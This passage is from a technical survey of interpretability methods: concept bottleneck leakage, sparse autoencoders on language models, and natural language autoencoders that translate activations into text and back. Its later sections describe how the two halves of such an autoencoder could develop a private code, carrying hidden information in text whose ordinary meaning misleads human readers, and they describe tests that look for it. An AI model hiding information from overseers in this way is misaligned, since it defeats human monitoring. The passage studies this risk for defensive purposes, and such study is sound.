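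Steering by a named concept therefore does not require an autoencoder. In the full version, the decoder generates the image from the code alone, which guarantees that the code contains everything the image depends on. The controller reads concepts from w, but image generation bypasses them, so Kulkarni and colleagues do not count the controller as an interpretable model.

The guarantee covers the whole code, though, and 40 of its 56 numbers have no label. The researchers looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of these numbers and found one that responded to earrings and another that responded to sunglasses, neither of which was on their list of concepts. A person who reads only the labeled numbers would miss both and couldn't tell what else was missing.

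### Concept leakage

A named entry can also encode information beyond what its name describes, a problem researchers call concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether a person is male, in which the entry for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. The entry may still correctly indicate who is young, and the leak does not lower the classifier's accuracy, so the leak is easy to overlook.

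Suppose a classifier must tell apart cars, buses, boats and canoes from a single entry for "has wheels". The entry is 0.9 for cars, 0.8 for buses, 0.2 for boats and 0.1 for canoes. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%, but the classifier can still identify all four vehicles from the exact values. An encoder can similarly hide a second quantity in the later digits of a number.

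Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured leakage with a score for each concept:

leakage = (information in the entry about the class − information in the true concept about the class) ÷ entropy of the class

Negative results count as zero. In the example, the class has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing whether a vehicle really has wheels provides 1 bit, and the entry provides 2, so the leakage is 0.5.

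Their most telling result comes from PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all coarse body or object parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true concepts as yes-or-no values was right about 12% of the time. Bottleneck models scored 9–10% with yes-or-no entries and 71–75% with continuous entries, close to the 77% of an unrestricted network. Both kinds predicted 98–99% of the concept labels correctly, so most of the extra accuracy must have come from information that the named concepts do not contain. Some of that information may be harmless, such as how clearly a wheel shows in the picture, but someone who reads "has wheels" does not receive it.

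Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in the models with yes-or-no entries, though *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such entries can leak too. For example, an entry's errors can follow a pattern that reveals the class.

A model can get a low score by ignoring its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the same kind of score for four designs, with one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth, an energy-based model, scored 0.0017 because it predicts the class from the image without using its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that is harder to pass by accident. It scrambles the concept labels and retrains the model. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for a dataset with ten classes. An existing design that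 uses CLIP in place of human labels stayed well above chance.

Researchers disagree about whether unlabelled entries help. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), one group blamed leakage on bottlenecks that are too small and added unlabelled entries so the named ones would not have to carry extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such entries as a bypass that can carry information about the class and about other concepts. Both can be true of the same model, because extra entries may reduce leakage into the named ones while also making them less necessary.

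The pressure to encode extra detail should be stronger in an autoencoder than in a classifier. A classifier needs only enough information to choose a class, whereas an autoencoder can lower its loss by encoding any detail of the input that fits in the code. High concept accuracy, such as the 86.56% for faces, does not rule out this extra detail, because the "has wheels" entry was also fully accurate.

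The 2024 generator also had an unlabelled part, and its designers added a loss that pushes the unlabelled directions towards right angles with the named ones. The unlabelled part can still copy a named concept, because if a smile moves the activation by the same amount along two perpendicular directions, either one reveals the smile. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have since built a bottleneck with more than 33,000 named concepts into a language model with 8 billion parameters. They report that larger models route more of each prediction through the named concepts, so a longer list of concepts and a larger model may both shrink the unnamed part.

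Even a list of 33,000 concepts has to be fixed before training begins, and the list for faces did not include earrings. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reverses this order by using a sparse autoencoder to find candidate concepts in an image model's activations, then a language model to name them.

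## Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2023 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a language model's activations. People name the directions afterwards, so the SAE doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. In 2023 researchers tried this on small language models and found directions that responded to DNA sequences or to legal terms. Others soon scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Much of the research since then has been about whether language models actually use the directions that SAEs learn.

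### More features than dimensions

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read one number at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have numbers. It can do this by giving each feature a direction instead of its own number. An activation of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers, so at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to one another. Far more can be nearly at right angles, and the small overlaps between them cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

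Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a passage about a muddy footprint and a broken window. To predict the word "burglary", the model has to combine both clues in one activation:

x = h₁ × "muddy footprint" + h₂ × "broken window" + …

Each phrase stands for a direction, and h₁ and h₂ are amounts. A researcher sees only the sum. An SAE estimates which directions went into it and how much of each, assuming that only a few did. This is the sparse coding problem from 1996, applied to activations instead of photographs.

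### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

The encoder and decoder of a standard SAE are

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the activation, z is the code and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The code is often 32 times as long as the activation. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero.

In the L1 version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss includes the L1 penalty from sparse coding:

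loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

In the TopK version, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error with no penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, labeled "French" (1, 0), "legal" (0, 1) and "recipe" (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, its scores for them are 3, 4 and 5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activation. The table compares this code with two others, using λ = 1 for the L1 loss.

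| Code (French, legal, recipe) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | L1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.75 |

The last code has the lowest L1 loss, although it underestimates the amount of "recipe". This shrinkage is a known drawback of the L1 penalty, and TopK avoids it.

Suppose instead that the text was a French contract, and the model added 3 units of French to 4 units of legal language. The activation is still (3, 4), so both versions still encode the text as a recipe. The reconstruction is perfect or nearly perfect, and the code is sparser than the true combination of features, but anyone who reads the code will be wrong about the text. Nothing in either loss could correct this mistake.

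Later variants change how the code becomes sparse. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation from the first few entries of the code alone, and also from longer and longer runs of entries, up to the full code. According to *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), this pushes common, general concepts towards the front of the code.

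### Labels come after training

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what the texts have in common. The decoder doesn't use these names, so shuffling them wouldn't change the reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure to score the labels:

1. They collected up to 15 passages that activated an entry most strongly, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description.
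2. They assembled 100 test passages, of which 50 activated the entry and 50 were random passages that did not.
3. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the description to predict which passages would activate the entry.
4. The score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

This measures whether a label predicts when an entry is active, not how the entry affects the model's output. It can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. If an entry is active only on country names in legal citations, the label "legal citations" would still score well, because few random passages contain any citations.

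Paulo and Belrose used a similar test on an SAE with about 32,000 entries, trained on Pythia-160M. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the entries scored below 0.62. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but a second training run produced no matching entry.

### Comparison with random directions

If high scores mean that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE prevented from learning them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and in the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

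The soft-frozen version performed nearly as well as a fully trained SAE. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. When a classifier had to detect a concept from a single entry, the soft-frozen version scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72. On a test of targeted edits, the soft-frozen version scored slightly higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

However, a "soft-frozen" decoder can learn more than its name suggests. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to adapt in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The strictly random versions did worse on several tests. With JumpReLU, the FVE was 0.85 with full training and 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, but only 0.58 with a random decoder and 0.60 with a random encoder. Only about 30% of the entries with a random encoder had labels that scored above 0.7. The exception was detecting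 concepts, where a random decoder matched full training at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

So training does add something, but the usual scores can't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues use the result to criticize the tests, not to reject SAEs.

### Recovering known features

Artificial activations allow a direct check because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real data. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 entries and the correct level of sparsity.

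| SAE | FVE | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was the same for all four, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none despite an FVE of about 0.67.

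This is a hard test because the number of active features is a fifth of the number of dimensions, a much higher ratio than in the SAEs trained on Gemma. The true features would have given an FVE of 1, so a dictionary with an FVE of only 0.71 could still be wrong.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features were correlated, and others could occur only when a broader one did, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although their reconstructions were poor. They scored at most about 0.88 out of 1 at detecting when a feature was present, while classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974.

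Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the highest FVE but matched the true features poorly. Their encoder picks directions one at a time, each chosen to best fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions raised the FVE of these SAEs and worsened their match with the true features, because the more flexible encoder was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

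### Repeated training runs

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, but researchers can check whether two training runs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, compared with 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, and wider codes reduced it. L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

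Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that as training data increases, reconstruction quality levels off long before the learned features do. They trained SAEs on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. Reconstruction was modestly worse than the reference with 5 million activations and generally very close with 25 or 50 million. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference.

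| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

An engineer who stopped training once the reconstruction looked good could therefore have a dictionary that would change substantially with more data.

The unstable features seem to matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted groups of features from their GPT-2 SAEs and measured the effect on the FVE and on GPT-2's predictions. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but deleting the stable features still had a much larger effect on both measures. Labels for unstable features also tended to describe surface details, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of labels for stable features.

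Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace of activation space each time. The axes differed, as they can in a linear autoencoder when only the subspace is determined. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, as measured by FVE.

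### When recovery is provable

Two papers from June 2025 reached different conclusions about whether an SAE can recover the true features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an optimal solution for a simplified SAE and showed that it generally fails to recover them. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. Feature A points right, B points up and C points down. Their true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so B and C largely cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code is 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The decoder rebuilds the activation exactly, but someone reading the code would conclude that A is the strongest feature when it is the weakest.

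No encoder could do better from this activation, because B at 0.2 without any C would produce the same two numbers. Any later step in the language model that uses only this activation cannot distinguish the two cases either. The code is therefore wrong about what produced the activation, but it may reasonably describe the information the model can still recover from it.

Cancellation disappears if two features almost never occur together. Cui and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the best SAE recovers every feature and the solution is unique apart from order. Their proof also requires that no two feature directions form an acute angle. At most 2d directions can satisfy this in a space of d dimensions, so the result covers far fewer features than real SAEs assume.

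Chen and colleagues proved that recovery can also succeed when sparsity is less extreme. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of true features in positive amounts, and that the data meet several other statistical conditions. Their training method adjusts the constant b_enc for each entry so that the entry is active neither too often nor too rarely. Under their assumptions, this method recovers all the features. Their proof covers the solution that training reaches, while Cui and colleagues describe the best solution without showing that training finds it.

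For real language models, Chen and colleagues use a modified version that sets different target frequencies for different groups of entries. On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it produced more consistent features than TopK and balanced sparsity and error better than the L1 penalty. These results are experimental, and the proof would apply to a real model only if its activations met the statistical conditions.

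### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the codes could differ even if every training run found the same dictionary. With some dictionaries, for any encoder there is another that rebuilds the data just as accurately but activates different entries on some inputs. In the French contract example, an encoder allowed two active entries can describe (3, 4) either as French and legal or as a recipe.

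They also found a condition that prevents this. Take two random inputs and list all the entries that are active for either one. For any code z that uses only the listed entries, the dictionary D must roughly preserve its length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is a small number. The contract example fails badly. The difference between its two possible codes is (3, 4, −5), which has a squared length of 50, but D turns it into (0, 0). If the dictionary preserved lengths, two different codes could not produce the same activation.

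The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of entries and is infeasible to check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues' version covers only the combinations that occur in the data. They proved that an SAE is nearly identifiable if it meets their condition, it reconstructs almost every input well, and the features in its training data appear in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts. The remaining differences between runs vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

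The modified SAE, called iSAE, allows negative entries and adds a penalty for breaking the length condition. A further version replaces the one-pass encoder with five refinement steps. The table gives the reconstruction error (lower is better) and how much the sets of active entries overlap between runs, where 1 means full agreement. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE | Synthetic: error, overlap | Pythia-160M: error, overlap | DINOv2: error, overlap |
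|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447, 0.11 | 0.166, 0.40 | 0.217, 0.52 |
| TopK with negative entries | 0.318, 0.49 | 0.177, 0.63 | 0.235, 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.318, 0.49 | 0.179, 0.53 | 0.237, 0.59 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.001, 1.00 | 0.148, 0.38 | 0.191, 0.36 |

On synthetic data, the five-step encoder gave almost perfect reconstruction and almost identical codes, as the theorem predicts. On both real models it again had the lowest error, but it also had the least overlap. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the training process, since the encoder can clearly find good codes. How closely the codes agree also depends partly on the measure. On Pythia, the average distance between matched codes was 0.30 for the five-step encoder and 0.49 for TopK, so the disagreements may have involved mostly small entries.

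The iSAE without the extra steps improved the overlap on both models but slightly increased the error. On Pythia, however, allowing negative entries alone worked better than also adding the penalty. The theorem's guarantee is strongest at zero error, and the errors on real activations are far from zero.

### Bilinear autoencoders

The theory so far assumes that each feature varies in strength along one straight line. Some concepts may have other shapes. The days of the week, for instance, might form a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE would have to cover the ring with several directions, and different training runs could divide it up differently.

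*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight lines with quadratic functions. The simplest entry is (w · x)², the squared length of the activation along a direction w. A composite entry is a weighted sum of a few such squares. If a ring lies in the plane of the first two coordinates, x₁² + x₂² is constant around it, so one composite entry can describe the whole ring.

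The autoencoder rebuilds the product of every pair of numbers in the activation, rather than the activation itself. For (3, 4), these products are 3 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 4 × 4, or 9, 12, 12 and 16. Each entry in the code is a weighted sum of the products, so researchers can work out which shapes it responds to from its weights, without running any text. One drawback is that the code cannot distinguish an activation from its opposite, because (−3, −4) has the same products as (3, 4).

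Dooms and colleagues tested three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Unrestricted quadratic entries gave the lowest error, followed by composites and then single squares. But the unrestricted entries typically involved almost every dimension, which makes their shapes hard to interpret. Five dimensions were enough to capture most composites. One composite entry placed uses of the word "drug" between mentions of coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers chose this example by hand and left for future work any tests of how the entries affect the model's behaviour.

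Individual entries remained unstable with the new shapes. When bilinear autoencoders differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty, their matched entries agreed by 15–50%, although the subspaces those entries spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that asking which set of entries is easiest to interpret at a competitive level of error may be more useful than asking which set is the true one.

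*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) challenges the straight-line assumption in another way. It adds a component that models how features combine, since "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". Training this component together with an SAE cut the reconstruction error by 41.3%. However, most of the benefit came from the component's linear part, which alone reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 50.9%. Adding the nonlinear part raised that only to 51.9%. The result is therefore better evidence that the original SAE was missing information than that the missing information was nonlinear.

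### The case for sparse autoencoders

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the strongest recent defence of the idea that SAEs find real features. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features, that the features' directions are distinct enough, and that the features occur in all combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K entries for some activations.

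They illustrate the reasoning with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

They also proved that an SAE too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones, if its sparsity is suitable and its loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible. Features in a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones. They tested this on two models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with mostly 0% and never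 more than 15% for PCA.

These results are compatible with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. A small dictionary contains mostly common features, and a wide one adds many rare features that seldom reappear when training is repeated. The results also fit the synthetic tests, in which SAEs recovered mainly the common features. But the theorem assumes a nearly optimal loss, and the SAEs that missed most features in those tests had losses far from optimal.

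SAEs also make activations easy to edit. Because the decoder adds up directions, researchers can remove a feature by subtracting its direction times its value in the code. If the code for the French contract is (3, 4, 0), removing "legal" changes the activation from (3, 4) to (3, 0), and the language model can continue from the edited activation. Researchers can also copy values from one code to another. In one standard test, they copy values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

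Some uses of SAEs don't require the features to be the model's own. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on representations of words in context combined with the probabilities that language models assign to those words. The features pick out specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another. For this purpose, a feature only has to be coherent and reveal a real difference in performance.

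Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports current scores for a widely used SAE with about 65,000 entries, trained on Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicting when an entry is active from its label | 0.839 |
| Detecting a concept from five entries | 0.800 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.763 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.706 |

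These scores barely changed when Chanin repeated the tests. Two other popular tests, which measure the effects of deleting features, were much less reliable, and in some settings their scores fell as training progressed. The benchmarks also often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

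Even with accurate labels, reading a whole activation takes work. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma used 80 to 320 active entries per activation, depending on the setting, so a reader would have to combine that many labels to understand one activation.

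## Natural language autoencoders, which use text as the latent code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as its latent code, so the reader doesn't have to combine labels. Its encoder, the verbalizer, is a language model that writes a short description of an activation. Its decoder, the reconstructor, is another language model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

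Several researchers arrived at this design independently. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture, called Consistency Lens, in 2023, as Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Fraser-Taliente devised Anthropic's version during a research fellowship there, and the team published it in May 2026. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes a smaller version.

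The design doesn't need labelled data, which is scarce. Researchers had previously trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations, but they could train only on questions whose answers they knew, for instance from the source text. Reconstruction provides a training signal without known answers, much as translating a sentence into another language and back gives a rough check on the translation.

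In Chalnev's early experiments, the verbalizer described activations from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, 95.7% were closer to their own original than to any other. But for a passage about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. On each of six yes-or-no questions, a simple classifier given the activation scored higher than a language model given the description. On whether a text was positive, for example, the classifier scored 88.5% and the language model 72.5%.

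### From an activation to text and back

An NLA starts from three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, stays frozen and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through. The second becomes the verbalizer and the third the reconstructor.

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its layers then process. An embedding has as many numbers as an activation, so one can take the other's place. Anthropic's version uses this to feed an activation to the verbalizer:

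1. The system scales the activation to a fixed length and inserts it into a fixed prompt, where the embedding of one special token would normally go.
2. The prompt asks the verbalizer to describe the meaning of this vector in four or five snippets of text. The verbalizer writes them one token at a time, choosing each at random according to its own probabilities.
3. The reconstructor reads the finished text inside a second fixed prompt. It has only the early layers of the original model, up to the layer that supplied the activation.
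4. The system takes the reconstructor's activation at the last token of that prompt, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant. The result is the rebuilt activation.

The vector's length in step 1 makes a noticeable difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a vector much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. Their rule of thumb is the 75th percentile of the lengths of the target's activations at that layer.

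The learned matrix and constant in step 4 are necessary because the reconstructor has processed a description, while the target model processed the original text. Šekrst and Geld explain that these two inputs produce activations in different regions of the same space, and the matrix and constant move one region onto the other.

### A warm start on imagined thoughts

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, which is supervised training on example descriptions. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage, without seeing the activation, and writes an analysis of up to 200 words. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and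 the reconstructor learns the reverse.

Claude's instructions are to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to say what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the passage ends. One passage about Korean history breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's analysis mentions the unfinished title, the formal style of the chronicle and the cabinet meeting that the text is about to describe.

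These descriptions are guesses about what an activation might contain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the guesses introduce unknown biases. The format survives later training, so the finished explanations are still short paragraphs with topic headings. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), a commentary on the method, objects that part of every explanation therefore reflects Opus's idea of how a model's thoughts should sound. The objection seems right about the style, but whether it also applies to the content depends on how much the next stage of training corrects the guesses.

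### Regression for one half, reinforcement learning for the other

After the warm start, training no longer uses Claude's descriptions. It lowers the usual reconstruction loss, with every activation scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It predicts the original activation from the text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of separate word choices, and no word is halfway between "French" and "Italian". As with the graphics engine, the solution is trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer tries several descriptions, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward is minus the logarithm of the squared error.

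Suppose an activation comes from a French rental contract and the verbalizer writes four descriptions. The errors in this table are invented.

| Description | Squared error | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French contract, about to name the tenant | 0.2 | 1.61 | +0.69 |
| Legal text | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Italian rental contract | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Recipe for onion soup | 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.69 |

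Training raises the probability of the first description and lowers that of the last. The second and third receive the same reward, although one is vague but true and the other is detailed but wrong about the language. The reward depends only on what the reconstructor produces from the description.

Training also subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current verbalizer and the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. The divergence measures how much the two versions differ in the probabilities they give to each next token, so the penalty grows as the writing departs from its initial style.

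Both halves learn from the same batch of explanations, and each treats the other as fixed during a step. The reward includes a logarithm because, in early experiments, a few activations were far longer than the rest and dominated the error. Scaling every activation to length 1 now prevents this. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower, but the text was better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

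### Why the text stays readable

Just as an encoder and decoder can swap "low" and "high" without raising the loss, a verbalizer and reconstructor could learn to use "Italian" for everything French, or to use strings of meaningless symbols. Such text is a private code that carries information between the two halves, but not through its ordinary meaning.

The warm start makes it harder for training to arrive at a private code. The verbalizer and reconstructor both begin by using words in roughly their ordinary senses, so if the verbalizer suddenly wrote "Italian" for "French", the reconstruction would get worse and the verbalizer would lose reward. In early experiments without a warm start, the text in some runs became garbled even as the FVE rose.

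The penalty then discourages gradual drift. It compares the current verbalizer with the initial one on the same activation, so it should resist changes in meaning as well as style. If the initial verbalizer would have written "French", the penalty increases when the current one writes "Italian", even in a fluent sentence. However, this protection is only as good as the initial verbalizer. Claude could see whether a passage was in French but could only guess what a model was thinking about, so for claims about a model's thoughts, the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to a guess.

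The verbalizer could also copy out the original text instead of explaining the activation. The reconstructor would then process much the same words as the target model and arrive at much the same activation. Chalnev considers the incentive to copy especially strong because the reconstructor is an adapted copy of the target. Anthropic's explanations are under 500 tokens, too short to hold a complete training passage, but they sometimes quote whole sentences from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training could produce either copying or a private code, though they haven't seen either become dominant.

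### Reconstruction quality and cost

The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, so progress slows as training continues.

Open models give similar figures. The developer ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 after 800 steps. A typical finished NLA therefore leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The FVE doesn't measure whether the unexplained part affects what the model does next.

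Training takes a lot of compute because it involves two large language models at once. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Some of this compute may be shared across several models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of its target, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tried.

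Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of explanation. Auditors therefore have to choose which positions to read.

### Recovering facts that researchers already know

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of whether better reconstruction brings better explanations. Each test used situations in which they could expect an activation to contain a particular fact, and a language model had to work out that fact from the NLA's text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of the tests. The target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square is either always beside the correct option or always beside a wrong one,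 and the explanation should reveal which.

Scores on all five tests rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already provided nearly all of its ability on that test. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it scored highest on four of the five tests. The target models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a higher FVE doesn't guarantee more useful text across models.

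A language model that could read the original passage would probably do well on every test. The results therefore show that explanations contain more of the expected information as training continues, but they do not show that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the passage would miss.

Another experiment on what reconstruction training teaches had more mixed results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took Opus 4.6 verbalizers from different stages of training and retrained them to answer questions about activations. All of them did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations, but the version from the end of the warm start sometimes beat versions with more reinforcement learning. Training the model instead to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before the activation took less compute and often worked about as well.

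### Tests for a private code

If the exact wording carries hidden information, rewriting the text should damage the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor evidently relies on information that survives translation, which rules out a code based on word order or unusual spellings.

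Translating the verbalizer's text does not rule out a code based on meanings. If the verbalizer always wrote "Italian" for French texts, a translator would write "italien", and the reconstructor could still recover the right activation.

Two other changes reduced the FVE substantially. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard both drops as expected, since the rewritten text contains less information. But the second drop also indicates that some of the text that helped the reconstructor was probably false, because two contradictory claims cannot both be true.

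The quality of the writing also fell steadily during training. The reward doesn't depend on good prose, and the penalty only slows the decline.

### True and false claims

NLAs produce many confabulations, which are fluent but false claims about the thing they describe. One explanation for a short rhyme about a rabbit quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. To measure the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims about each passage and checked them against the text.

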